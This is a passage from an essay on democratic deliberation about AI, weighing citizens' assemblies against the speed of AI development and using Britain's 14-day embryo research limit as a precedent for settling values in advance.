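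Governments can ask broader questions without taking years. Between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly chosen citizens spent three weekends discussing AI's place in Europe. Even doubling every four months, the horizon would less than double in that period. The citizens could advise the presidency but not bind it.

### Settling values in advance

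Amodei says that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", and wants companies to set voluntary standards while governments legislate (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Holding an assembly before legislating would take even longer. A panel might spend nine months deciding whether an AI assistant may send emails without approval, and by then companies might be using assistants to run whole departments. Only developers can act within days, so a strict insistence on speed leaves the decision with them.

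In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha accepts that politics moves too slowly for AI but notes that its slowness is often a virtue. A hurried panel may adopt the first plausible account it hears, which is likely to come from AI companies because they know the most about their models.

The case for deliberation is stronger for questions that don't depend on the latest model. For instance, a panel of citizens could discuss whether a company may expose everyone to a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for new medicines, or who should compensate people who lose their jobs. The answer to the first question doesn't change when a model's horizon grows from 10 hours to 50. Experts would still have to estimate the actual chance of catastrophe, but they could update their estimate without calling the panel back.

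Britain has settled a question of this kind in advance. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for research, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Scientists could not keep embryos alive that long at the time, and only came close in 2016, so the rule restricted little research for its first quarter of a century.

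The committee was not a citizens' assembly, and its rule was unusually easy to check because that only required counting days. Once the limit began to restrict research, some scientists asked for a longer one, since they could now describe what they would learn from older embryos. People may likewise accept a limit on AI while they lose nothing by it and reconsider when it keeps them from getting a new treatment.

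People who deliberate in advance may fail to imagine the choice they will face. A panel that had considered only job losses would have no answer ready if many people began to prefer AI companions to their friends. Advance decisions are therefore most useful for harms people can already describe, such as an AI-assisted epidemic. A panel could decide how much risk of such harms it would accept and who should have the power to stop a release, then review its answer when circumstances change. The public can only give its view later on effects nobody has described yet, and it will have more choice then if developers have avoided steps they can't reverse.
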